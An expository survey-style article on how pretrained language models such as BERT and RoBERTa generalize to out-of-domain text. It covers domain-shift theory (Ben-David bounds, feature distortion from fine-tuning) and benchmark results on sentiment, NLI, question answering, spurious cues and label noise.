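# Out-of-domain generalization of pretrained language models

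## Domains, tasks and the ways a pretrained model is adapted

Out-of-domain generalization is a model's ability to do a task on a different kind of text from the kind it learned the task on. Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of general text, then adapt it to a task with examples of one kind, such as customer reviews labeled positive or negative. Generalization matters because users then apply the model to whatever text they have. Accuracy often falls at this last step, by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half the score.

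In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained T5, a language model from Google, to classify Amazon product reviews as negative, neutral or positive, using 10,000 reviews of each class. The model's accuracy was 90.94% on Amazon reviews it had not seen in training, 75.16% on sentences from film reviews, and 49.90% on tweets from SemEval, a recurring competition in language processing. They had balanced the tweets across the same three labels, so random guessing would have scored about 33%. The drop in accuracy depends a good deal on where the new text comes from.

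### What changes when the domain changes

Researchers use the word *domain* loosely to mean a source (Twitter, Wikipedia), a topic (books, kitchen appliances), a genre (film reviews, telephone transcripts) or a style. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the word has no clear definition, then formally define a domain as a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over texts X and labels Y. This distribution specifies how likely each text is to appear with each label. A domain shift is then a move from a source domain S, which supplied the labelled examples, to a target domain T for which P_S(X, Y) ≠ P_T(X, Y).

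*Distribution shift* is the wider term for any such difference between training and test data, including changes that people wouldn't usually call a new domain, such as adding typing errors to the same reviews. But many papers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) to mean a change of source, topic, genre or style. Test text is *in-domain* if it comes from the source domain and *out-of-domain* otherwise.

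The joint distribution of texts X and labels Y splits into two factors, P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X). P(X) describes which words and subjects are common and which are rare. P(Y | X) describes how a given text is labelled. Either factor can change while the other stays the same.

Both the text and the labelling change between Amazon and Twitter, though the change in labelling is easier to miss. Tweets are short, full of slang and mostly not about products. Yuan and colleagues took the Amazon labels from star ratings, keeping only reviews with one, three or five stars. "Neutral" there means three stars, and customers who give three stars have often found something to like and something to complain about. Annotators labelled the tweets by reading them, and a tweet that merely reports when a concert starts counts as neutral. For the film reviews, annotators scored each sentence from 0 to 1, and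 the neutral sentences are those in the middle fifth of the scale. A model that had learned the Amazon rule perfectly would still get some of the tweets wrong, however well it understood Twitter slang. Some of the 41-point fall is therefore due to different definitions of "neutral", but nobody knows how much.

### Three tasks and their data

Most research on the subject uses sentiment analysis, natural language inference or extractive question answering. A task here means a fixed kind of input and a fixed kind of answer.

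The opening case is an example of sentiment analysis, the task of deciding what attitude a text expresses. The review "Stopped charging after two weeks" is negative. The usual datasets are Amazon product reviews, user reviews from the film site IMDb, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), whose sentences come from reviews on the site Rotten Tomatoes. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) pairs the two film datasets because they share a subject but differ in style. SST's texts are short and written by experts, while IMDb's are long and written by amateurs. The paper uses versions of both datasets that have only positive and negative labels. Dropping the neutral class makes the task easier and removes the class on which labelling rules differ most.

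Sentiment depends on the domain because many of the words that express it do. "Terrible" is negative in every domain, but "well-written" is praise for a book and "reliable" is praise for a toaster. How much this hurts a model depends on how different the domains are, which varies widely between studies. Hendrycks and colleagues split Amazon reviews into seven product categories, including women's clothing and men's clothing, and split restaurant reviews from the site Yelp by cuisine. Calderon and colleagues used five Amazon product types alongside airline reviews. Moving from women's to men's clothing and moving from reviews to tweets both count as domain shifts under the formal definition, so a claim that a model is "robust to domain shift" is hard to interpret without knowing which shift is meant.

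In natural language inference (NLI), a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". This pair comes from the Stanford corpus SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. SNLI has about 570,000 pairs, and its premises are captions of photographs from the Flickr30k collection. Crowdworkers saw each caption without its photograph and wrote three hypotheses, one definitely true of the scene, one possibly true and one definitely false.

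Bowman and colleagues also describe the pair "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic ...", whose label depends on whether the two sentences must describe the same event. If they must, they contradict each other; if they may describe different sinkings, the right label is neutral. Both conventions are valid, but a model trained under one will mislabel such pairs in a test built under the other. SNLI largely avoids this ambiguity because both sentences in a pair describe the same photograph.

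MNLI, the successor to SNLI, uses different kinds of text but labels them in nearly the same way. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected 433,000 pairs with premises from ten sources, including fiction, government documents, travel guides, transcribed telephone calls and the report of the 9/11 Commission. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, point out that annotators of the two corpora worked from very similar instructions, and they take the three labels to mean the same in both. Single annotators matched the majority label 89.0% of the time in SNLI and 88.7% in MNLI, which is consistent with that assumption but does not prove it.

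Only five of MNLI's ten genres appear in its training set. The test set has a *matched* half, drawn from those five genres, and a *mismatched* half, drawn from the other five. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, one of the strongest NLI networks of its day, on MNLI and got 72.3% on the matched half and 72.1% on the mismatched half. The same network scored 60.7% on SNLI's photo captions. The change of genre within MNLI therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, while the change of corpus lowered it by more than eleven. A plausible reason for the small drop within MNLI is that one pool of 387 workers wrote the hypotheses for every genre, so a new genre changes only the premise and leaves the hypothesis in a familiar style. Yuan and colleagues later left the mismatched half out of their own tests because they found the two halves too similar.

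In extractive question answering, the model receives a passage and a question and must answer with a span of words copied from the passage. Given "The Rhine rises in the Swiss Alps and flows into the North Sea" and the question "Where does the Rhine rise?", the answer is "the Swiss Alps". The standard dataset is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, with more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages. Researchers change the domain by applying the same procedure to passages from the *New York Times*, Reddit or Amazon, or by moving to a dataset with another kind of question, such as Natural Questions, which consists of queries that people typed into Google. Calderon and colleagues instead create domains within SQuAD by having annotators sort its articles into six topics, including history, philosophy and technology.

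The usual score for this task is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives credit for partial overlap. Suppose the reference answer is "Swiss Alps" and the model returns "Alps". Every word the model returned is right, so precision is 1. It found one of the two reference words, so recall is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 100 × (2 × 1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or about 67. F1 also depends on how long a span annotators tend to mark. If one dataset's annotators mark long spans and another's mark short ones, a model trained on one and tested on the other loses points even where it has located the answer.

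### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

Pretraining is training on large amounts of general text before the model gets any particular task. The training program hides some of the words in a passage, or cuts the passage off, and the model predicts what is missing. This requires no annotator, because the text itself contains the right answer. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right word more probable next time. Google trained BERT, released in 2018, on roughly 3 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). Facebook trained RoBERTa, BERT's successor, on more than 160 gigabytes of raw text.

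There are three common ways to turn such a model into a sentiment classifier. The first, fine-tuning, continues the training on labelled examples of the task. The program feeds in a review, compares the model's label with the right one, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over thousands of reviews. Calderon and colleagues used 10,000 training reviews for each sentiment domain and 50,000 sentence pairs for each NLI domain. The model also learns regularities that hold only in that one collection of texts. If Amazon reviews with the word "refund" are nearly always negative, the model will learn to associate the word with negative sentiment, which will not help it classify tweets about tax and may cause errors.

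Zero-shot use does not change the model's weights. The user writes an instruction ("Is the following text negative, neutral or positive?"), adds the text, and takes the model's continuation as the answer. In-context learning doesn't change the weights either, but the prompt includes a few solved examples, called demonstrations, before the new text. Both methods need a model that can follow a written prompt, which in practice has meant larger models than those people fine-tune. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, prompted two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, and Meta's LLaMA-7B.

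The meaning of "out-of-domain" depends on how the model is adapted. For a fine-tuned model, text is out-of-domain when it comes from a different source than the labelled training data. For in-context learning, Calderon and colleagues compare the test text with the demonstrations in the prompt, so a tweet is out-of-domain after five Amazon reviews but not after five tweets. Yuan and colleagues tested both kinds of prompt. One would expect the domain to matter less with in-context learning than with fine-tuning, since a few examples in a prompt influence a model less than thousands of weight updates.

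Zero-shot use has no source domain, because the user gives the model no examples of the task. A difference between the model's scores on Amazon reviews and on tweets therefore shows only that one test is harder for that model. The only training data left to compare a test with is the pretraining text, and it is doubtful whether a test can be called "out-of-domain" relative to that text. Yuan and colleagues concede that nobody can say which of their datasets are new to models trained on huge public collections, and that text written after a model's training cutoff is the only shift they can be sure of. The presence of a benchmark's domain, texts or answers in the pretraining data is called exposure.

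### The source drop

The simplest measure of the damage is a subtraction. Let SS be the score of a model that trained on the source domain and takes its test there, and ST the score of the same model on the target domain. Then

source drop = SS − ST.

For the Amazon classifier on tweets, this difference is 90.94 − 49.90 = 41.04 points, and for the MNLI network on photo captions it is 72.3 − 60.7 = 11.6 points. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the same quantity as the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. A negative value means the model performs better outside its training domain than within it.

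The drop from in-domain to out-of-domain score is easy to misread. Losing ten points on a two-label task, where guessing already scores 50%, removes a larger share of what the model had learned than losing ten points on a three-label task. A more serious problem is that the two scores come from different tests, one of which may be harder. Photo captions are the easier text here. ESIM scored 86.7% on them when trained on captions, so the 11.6-point drop understates how much a model could gain from such training. The target drop avoids this problem by using a model trained on the new domain as its reference, while effective robustness compares a model's out-of-domain score with the one predicted from its in-domain score.

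Before pretraining became standard, researchers treated generalization to new domains as a problem of *domain adaptation*. In *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007) reasoned that people express sentiment differently about different products and that nobody can label reviews of every kind. They therefore used unlabelled reviews of the new product to adjust a classifier trained on another. This removed, on average, 46% of the error that the change of product caused in an ordinary supervised classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguished that problem from their own, in which nobody adjusts the model to the new domain before the test, and most later work on pretrained models has followed them.

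Pretraining changed the problem, because reviews, tweets and encyclopedia articles are not new to a model whose pretraining text included them. It is unclear whether this exposure reduces the drop in performance when the domain changes or only raises scores in both the original and new domains. It is also unclear whether a large prompted model is more robust than a small fine-tuned one. If the large model was trained on much of the public web, the benchmarks that researchers call out-of-domain may not be out of its domain.

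## What theory says about carrying a skill from one domain to another

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves an upper bound on the error of a two-label classifier that learns from labelled source texts and is then applied to a target domain. The classifier's error on the target is at most the sum of its error on the source, a measure of divergence between the two bodies of text, and the error of the best single classifier for both. The paper defines a domain as a distribution over texts together with a labelling rule, which matches the split into P(X) and P(Y | X) above.

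### The bound and its terms

Let H be the set of classifiers that a training procedure can produce, for example all linear classifiers over word counts. For every classifier h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The source error ε_S(h) is the fraction of source texts that h labels wrongly, and ε_T(h) is the same fraction on the target.

The divergence d(S, T) compares the source and target domains using pairs of classifiers from H. Each pair disagrees on some fraction of source texts and some fraction of target texts, and ½ d is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair. For example, if two classifiers disagree on 5% of product reviews and 30% of tweets, then ½ d is at least 0.25. Differences between the domains don't increase d if they don't affect the output of any classifier in H.

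The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any one classifier in H achieves. It is small when one classifier has low error on both domains.

In an example with invented numbers, a sentiment classifier trained on product reviews mislabels 8% of new ones. The single classifier with the lowest combined error would mislabel 4% of product reviews and 6% of film reviews, so λ = 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10. The rate at which two classifiers disagree differs by at most 15 points between product and film reviews, so ½ d = 0.15. The trained classifier's error on film reviews is then at most 0.08 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.33.

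The same example shows why the bound holds. The trained classifier is wrong on 8% of product reviews and the joint classifier on 4%, so they disagree on at most 12%. Moving to film reviews can raise their disagreement by at most 15 points, to 27%. The joint classifier is wrong on 6% of film reviews, so the trained one is wrong on at most 33%. Subtracting the 8% source error from both sides of the bound limits the source drop to ½ d + λ, which is 25 points here. The actual drop may be much smaller, or negative.

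Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence without any labels. They mix texts from the two domains and train a classifier to tell which domain each came from; the better it does, the further apart the domains are. λ can't be estimated this way because measuring it takes labelled target data, and a researcher with enough of that would not need to transfer a classifier. For Amazon reviews, Ben-David and colleagues assumed λ was negligible, because a classifier that gives positive weight to all positive words should work for every product.

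### What pretraining can change

A pretrained model turns a text into a list of numbers called a representation, and a classifier uses those numbers to assign a label. The bound also applies here, with H as the set of classifiers over representations. A better representation can lower both ½ d and λ. "Stopped charging after two weeks" and "Put me to sleep in twenty minutes" have no words in common, so a classifier over word counts learns nothing about one from the other. A model pretrained on many complaints of both kinds may give the two sentences similar representations, so that one rule covers both.

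Pretraining cannot remove the part of λ that arises when two datasets label the same input differently. A classifier gives the two sentences about sinking boats one label, contradiction or neutral, so it is wrong under one of the two conventions. If such pairs make up 10% of both datasets, λ is at least 0.10 however good the representation is. An instruction or a few labelled examples could specify which convention applies, but that information has to come from the target domain.

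Removing the divergence between two domains can ruin a classifier, as Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show with an example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. The source inputs are numbers spread evenly from −1 to 0, and those above −½ are positive. The target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and those below 1½ are positive. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" is perfect on both, so λ = 0. Adding 1 to every source number and subtracting 1 from every target number makes both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1. The divergence is then zero, but the positives are in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. Any label a classifier gives a point is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates always add up to 1.

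Something similar can happen with words. "Unpredictable" is praise for a thriller and a complaint about a car's steering, so a classifier can't interpret the word correctly in both domains if the representation drops the subject of the review. Differing label proportions cause a related problem. Suppose 80% of source reviews and 50% of target reviews are positive, and the representation makes the two domains indistinguishable. A classifier that is perfect on the source will call 80% of the target reviews positive, so at least 30% of its target labels will be wrong. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off.

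Zhao's counterexample concerns methods that deliberately train a network to make the domains indistinguishable. Ordinary pretraining has no such objective. Predicting a missing word usually requires keeping track of the subject, so the representation probably still shows whether a text is about a film or a car. That protects a pretrained model from the counterexample, but it also means that the measured divergence can stay large even when the model transfers well.

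### How fine-tuning can spoil good features

Fine-tuning can damage pretrained features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compares fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained layers and trains only a new final layer. For a simplified network with two linear layers, Kumar et al. proved that fine-tuning does worse than linear probing outside the training domain if the pretrained features are good and the new domain varies in ways that the training data do not.

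A model with two features shows how this happens. The numbers are invented, but the results follow from the paper's equations. The product feature scores the sentiment of product vocabulary, with +1 for "reliable" and −1 for "stopped charging". The film feature does the same for film vocabulary, with +1 for "gripping" and −1 for "tedious". A review's true sentiment is the sum of the two. The training data are product reviews, where the film feature is always zero. The product feature works only in this source domain, because film reviews don't use product vocabulary. The pretrained layer gives each feature a weight of 1 and adds them, and the head multiplies the sum by a number v, whose correct value is 1.

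Linear probing adjusts only v, which reaches 1 after training on product reviews alone. The model then scores film reviews correctly too.

Fine-tuning adjusts v and the weight on the product feature together until their product is 1, which is all that product reviews require. The weight on the film feature never changes, because that feature is always zero in product reviews and so doesn't affect the training error. If v starts at 0, training ends with v at about 0.79 and the product weight at about 1.27. The model then scores product reviews correctly, but gives "gripping" 0.79 instead of 1. If v starts at −2, as it can with random initialization, training ends with v at about −1.82 and the product weight at about −0.55. The model still scores product reviews correctly because the two minus signs cancel, but "gripping" now scores −1.82. The model therefore misclassifies praise for a film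 as a complaint, and no test on product reviews would reveal the error.

As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues propose training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, v would start at 1, and there would be no error left for fine-tuning to correct.

They tested this on ten shifts between image collections. Fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than linear probing in-domain (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower out-of-domain (59.3% against 66.2%). Training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole model gave 85.7% in-domain and 68.9% out-of-domain. Linear probing did better than fine-tuning out-of-domain on eight of the ten shifts, and the two exceptions were test sets built to copy the training collection closely. When they swapped in a weaker pretrained model on one task, fine-tuning did better out-of-domain, 71% to 66%. The two exceptions and the weaker-model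 result both fit the conditions of the theorem.

The evidence for the mechanism itself is weaker. The theory predicts that fine-tuning changes the representations of in-domain inputs more than those of out-of-domain inputs. On a dataset of animal photographs, the in-domain representations did change more, but only by about an eighth. None of these experiments used text, and the theorem assumes that one rule is correct in both domains, which amounts to setting λ to zero. Still, the argument suggests that prompting, which changes no weights, might lose less performance than fine-tuning when the domain changes. Later experiments compared the two on the same model.

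Spurious cues are a separate problem, and linear probing does not protect against them. Any method that fits product reviews closely will put weight on a word like "refund", even if the word predicts the label only in those reviews. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proved a result of this kind for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The trained weights are the sum of two parts. One part covers every direction in which the source data vary, and those data alone determine it. The other is whatever remains of the starting weights in directions where the source data do not vary. Pretraining supplies the starting weights, so it can affect how the classifier handles new kinds of input but cannot correct a bias in the source data.

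Results for logistic regression may not hold for deep networks, and pretraining could also make the features that reliably predict the label easier to learn than the spurious cue. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found little sign of this in images. They altered ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so that a colour tint predicted the label in training but not in the test. Pretrained models showed almost no effective robustness to this change, but a good deal when the test images had tints or orientations absent from training. In another experiment, training on 64 carefully balanced photographs produced a more robust hair-colour classifier than training on an entire large, biased collection.

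### Information that the model does not represent

A developer usually has labelled source texts and unlabelled target texts, and wants to know how well a model will do on the target texts. Developers commonly estimate this by averaging the model's errors on the source texts, giving more weight to those that resemble target texts. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) argue in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that such estimates tend to be too optimistic, because the reweighting can use only the information in the model's representation.

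Information can be missing because it lies outside the text, as with the writer's intentions or the annotator's background, or because the model loses it when turning the text into numbers, even though a human reader would notice it. For example, if a representation does not register sarcasm, sarcastic tweets look cheerful in it. If a classifier using that representation is right on 95% of cheerful product reviews, the method predicts about 95% accuracy on the sarcastic tweets, but the classifier would get nearly all of them wrong.

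Lin and colleagues bound the gap between the estimated loss and the true one:

gap ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The user can calculate σ and ν from the data. σ is larger when the representation predicts the model's errors poorly, and ν is larger when the reweighting is more uneven. C_Y measures how much the missing information would help to explain the errors, C_D measures how much it would help to explain the difference between the domains, and ρ measures how closely the two go together. If any of these three is zero, so is the gap. Missing information therefore causes a gap only if it affects the errors and differs between the domains. Nobody can calculate C_Y, C_D and ρ from the available data, so the user has to assume values for them.

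Lin and colleagues ran their main test on competition mathematics with GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI. The source was the MATH benchmark, and the targets were two altered versions of it, one with superficial changes to the problems and one with changes to their underlying logic. The standard estimate was too optimistic for both, and more so for the second. Reweighting with BERT or RoBERTa detected almost no difference between the original problems and those with changed logic, so it adjusted the estimate very little. Competition mathematics is quite different from sentiment or NLI, and part of the optimism may arise because GPT-4.1 had seen the MATH problems in its training data, as Lin and colleagues expected.

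They also trained small models to do well in the worst case the bound allows, which requires choosing a value for ρ × C_Y × C_D. The best value was about 0.8 for a shift from sentences that their writers meant as positive to ones meant as negative, and about 0.06 for hate speech on the social media sites Reddit and Gab. Assuming too large a value made the models worse. There is no obvious default for a new dataset, since the best value differed about thirteenfold between these two.

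### What the bounds leave open

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is a ceiling, and often a very high one. The version for real data has an extra term, because the divergence comes from a finite sample:

4 × √[(2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m].

Here m is the number of unlabelled texts from each domain, D measures how rich the set H is, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. Ben-David and colleagues' experiment on Amazon reviews used linear classifiers over 1,600 words and word pairs, which makes D 1,601, and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each product type. With m = 5,000 and 95% confidence, the term is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. For a linear classifier on BERT's 768-number representation, the term would still be about 0.6 with a million texts from each domain. Ben-David and colleagues dropped the term from their calculations and warned against reading the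 results as estimates of the true error. Even without the term, the divergence alone was well above ½ for books and DVDs, which as an error rate would be worse than guessing.

Even a tighter calculation would not predict the drop for a given model, because ½ d + λ does not depend on the classifier h. Two classifiers trained on the same representation have the same bound on their drop, even if one loses 2 points on film reviews and the other loses 20. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues does concern a particular way of training, but the size of the effect it describes depends on how far the pretrained features are from ideal ones, and nobody knows the ideal features of a real language model. In practice, theory supports at most a ranking, with larger drops on more distant domains, and only if λ is small. Researchers have since tested this ranking by training and testing on every pair of domains.

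## Early comparisons of pretrained transformers with older models

BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, networks that compute the representation of each word from all the other words in the passage. By 2020 they were well ahead of older models on tests from the same source as the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues measured whether that lead holds when the domain changes, and concluded that pretrained transformers generalize "far better than previous models". The results in their appendix support this much more for some shifts than for others.

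### Thirteen models and seven datasets

The simplest of the thirteen models was a bag of words, which records the words in a text but ignores their order. Others used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, from the word2vec and GloVe collections. Some of these models averaged the embeddings, some used an LSTM, which processes the words in order and updates a running summary, and some used a ConvNet, which processes short runs of neighbouring words. The pretrained transformers were BERT in two sizes, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a variant of BERT that reuses its weights across layers) and DistilBERT (a smaller network trained to imitate BERT).

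The older models also benefit from pretraining, since word2vec and GloVe embeddings are trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. But GloVe gives a word the same embedding wherever it occurs, while BERT represents "charge" differently in a battery review and a complaint about a restaurant bill.

Hendrycks and colleagues created domain shifts by splitting a dataset on its metadata or by pairing two similar datasets. Four of the seven datasets were the two film collections, the Yelp reviews and the Amazon reviews. The fifth, STS-B, contains sentence pairs that people rated for similarity in meaning. Its captions come from Images and MSRvid, and its news text comes from Headlines and MSRpar. The score is the correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones, where 100 is perfect and 0 means no relation. ReCoRD has questions about news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and its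 score is the percentage of answers that match exactly. They used three genres from MNLI: telephone calls, letters and face-to-face conversation.

The table gives some of the results Hendrycks and colleagues report, with the in-domain score on the left of each arrow and the out-of-domain score on the right. The LSTM and ConvNet use word2vec.

| Training → test | LSTM | ConvNet | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
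|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images → MSRvid | 75.7 → 38.3 | 81.8 → 62.0 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Headlines → MSRpar | 66.2 → −1.9 | 67.4 → 9.8 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| SST → IMDb | 87.5 → 78.0 | 85.3 → 81.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| IMDb → SST | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.0 → 83.0 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| American → Chinese restaurants | 88.0 → 87.2 | 89.6 → 88.6 | 90.8 → 91.0 | 93.0 → 90.8 |

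### Where the transformers lost less

The paper's main contrast is in the first row, where an LSTM lost more than 35 points of correlation, about half its score, while RoBERTa gained slightly. This is the most favourable of the four STS-B shifts for RoBERTa. In the shift from headlines to MSRpar, RoBERTa lost 15.8 points and BERT Large lost 24.7, although the LSTM's ratings no longer had any relation to the human ones.

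The results for film reviews depend on the direction of transfer. When the models were trained on SST and tested on IMDb, the ConvNet and BERT Base each lost 4.4 points and BERT Large lost 5.3. When they were trained on IMDb and tested on SST, the ConvNet lost 8.0 points and the LSTM 26.3, while BERT Base lost 4.3 and RoBERTa 3.4. Later work found the two datasets very similar, so even these drops come from a fairly mild shift.

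The models differ little on restaurant reviews. Across all twelve changes of cuisine, the pretrained transformers and the word2vec ConvNet all stayed within 2.8 points of their in-domain accuracy.

On MNLI, a BERT Base model trained on telephone calls scored 81.4% on telephone calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversation. The other transformers' scores also changed by less than two points. Hendrycks and colleagues report no older models on this task, so the result can't show an advantage for pretraining. The older network ESIM also lost almost no accuracy when the genre changed within MNLI, so most models probably handle that shift easily.

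Hendrycks and colleagues tested only BERT Base on the Amazon categories. It generalized well between men's, women's and baby clothing but poorly from baby clothing to music, which fits the ranking that theory supports. They considered the move to music closer to a domain adaptation problem than to the kind of shift they meant to study.

### How much depends on the measure

All of these comparisons use the source drop, and the ReCoRD results show how much test difficulty can distort it. BERT Base lost 6.6 points when trained on CNN and tested on the Daily Mail, but gained 3.6 when trained on the Daily Mail and tested on CNN. Every model except RoBERTa showed the same asymmetry, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the two test sets differ in difficulty.

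The target drop removes this effect. DocQA, the older question-answering network in the comparison, scored 30.8 on the Daily Mail after training there and 29.7 after training on CNN, a target drop of 1.1 points. The target drop was 1.5 points for BERT Base, 1.4 for BERT Large and 0.8 for RoBERTa. DocQA and RoBERTa therefore differ by only 0.3 points on this measure, although DocQA looks far more fragile by source drop, since it lost 9.3 points on this shift while RoBERTa gained 0.7.

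On film reviews, an older model can have a smaller target drop than a transformer. When tested on SST, the word2vec ConvNet scored 85.3% after training on SST and 83.0% after training on IMDb, a target drop of 2.3 points. BERT Base had a larger target drop of 4.3 points on the same test, but it was still more accurate than the ConvNet after training on IMDb, at 87.6%. With IMDb as the test, the ConvNet's target drop was 10.0 points and BERT's was 4.3. On semantic similarity, the transformers did much better on both score and target drop.

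### What might explain the smaller gaps

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that higher general accuracy doesn't explain why transformers lose less accuracy outside the training domain. Their IMDb results are the clearest evidence. The two ConvNets scored 91.0% on IMDb and BERT Base scored 91.8%, but on SST the ConvNets scored 83.0% and 80.0% and BERT scored 87.6%. Models with nearly equal in-domain accuracy differed by about five to eight points outside the domain. Among the transformers, higher accuracy didn't reliably narrow the gap either. BERT Large was more accurate than BERT Base on both film collections, but its drops were no smaller, and larger versions of ALBERT showed no improvement. These comparisons cover only a few models, and later studies revisit the effect of size with many more.

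The amount of pretraining text does not explain the difference by itself. GloVe's pretraining text had about 840 billion tokens, while BERT's had 3 billion. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of quantity, because GloVe compresses its text into one fixed embedding per word.

RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about ten times as much text as BERT Large and from more varied sources, had smaller drops on most of the harder shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as evidence that larger and more diverse pretraining data help. But RoBERTa's developers also changed the training procedure, so comparing these two models doesn't separate the effects of the data from those of the procedure. The claim that distillation, the method used to make DistilBERT, can reduce robustness also calls for caution. DistilBERT lost 10.2 points when it moved from CNN to the Daily Mail, compared with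 6.6 for BERT Base, but their target drops were closer, at 1.9 and 1.5.

The thirteen models also did not include a transformer without pretraining, so a smaller drop for BERT could come from its architecture rather than from pretraining.

### Spurious cues and rare counterexamples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained one copy of BERT Base on MNLI from random weights and fine-tuned another from its pretrained weights. They tested both on HANS, a challenge set (a test set built to defeat models that rely on a shortcut).

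The shortcut here is word overlap. In MNLI, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words usually follows from it. HANS has pairs for which this fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" contains every word of "The manager saw the tourists" but does not imply it.

The copy without pretraining scored 67.9% on MNLI and 49.9% on HANS, where guessing gives about 50%. The pretrained copy scored 84.5% on MNLI and 62.5% on HANS, and RoBERTa Large reached 89.1% and 77.1%. Pretraining therefore gave some protection against this spurious cue, while the transformer architecture alone gave none.

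Tu and colleagues then looked for the source of that protection. Among MNLI's 393,000 training pairs, they found 727 that resemble the difficult HANS cases, in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. They sorted all the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with those with the most overlap. After they removed 6.4%, most pretrained models were near chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did no harm. The pretrained models had learned from a small number of counterexamples that the other models could not use.

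Rare counterexamples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three to five passes through the training data, while its accuracy on the high-overlap pairs kept rising until about the tenth. An earlier study that trained the same model for less time reported 53.8% on HANS, about nine points lower than Tu and colleagues' result. A developer who stops training when in-domain accuracy levels off would miss this gain. Across five runs of BERT Base, the standard deviation was 3.4 points on HANS and 0.1 on MNLI, so a difference of a few points between two models' out-of-domain scores may be due to chance.

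Pretraining did not help on PAWS, a second challenge set. Its sentence pairs contain the same words in a different order, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The models were trained on question pairs from Quora, where two questions with the same words are almost always paraphrases. BERT Base scored 36.1% on PAWS, below the 40.6% of the same model without pretraining, and RoBERTa Large scored 39.5%. Tu and colleagues attribute the difference between the PAWS and HANS results to the complexity of the sentences. When they trained on the challenge sets directly, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but the models struggled to reach 90% on PAWS even with nearly 12,000 examples.

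Adding related datasets to training raised BERT Base's score on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 counterexamples from the Quora data eliminated most of the gain, which suggests that the extra datasets mainly helped the model learn from counterexamples already in the Quora data.

This limits what we can conclude from Hendrycks and colleagues' result. A pretrained model can make good use of a few training examples that contradict a shortcut, but Tu and colleagues found no sign that it learns the right rule without them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about biased source data. The limit matters more when the source data contain a strong regularity that fails in the target than for moves such as IMDb to SST, where the same words mostly express the same sentiment in both domains.

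### Training data with wrong labels

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, trained ten of the models from the 2020 comparison on SST and IMDb with 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the sentiment labels flipped, and left the evaluation labels correct. With two labels, flipping 70% amounts to flipping 30% and swapping the class names, so the higher levels largely repeat the lower ones.

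In the paper's main table, the best transformer score without label noise was 94.3%, and the best LSTM score was 86.3%. With 30% of labels flipped, the LSTMs scored higher, with 82.9% to the transformers' 80.4%. Mishra and colleagues summarize such changes by dividing the change in noise by the resulting change in accuracy. Between these two noise levels, this gives about 9 for the LSTMs and 2.2 for the transformers.

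That measure favours models whose accuracy barely changes, even if it was low to begin with. A model that adds up word2vec embeddings got the highest overall score despite having the lowest accuracy on clean data. The evidence for the transformers' weakness is also inconsistent. In the appendix's list of maximum accuracies, RoBERTa and BERT Large reach 88.7% and 88.0% with 30% of labels flipped, ahead of both LSTMs.

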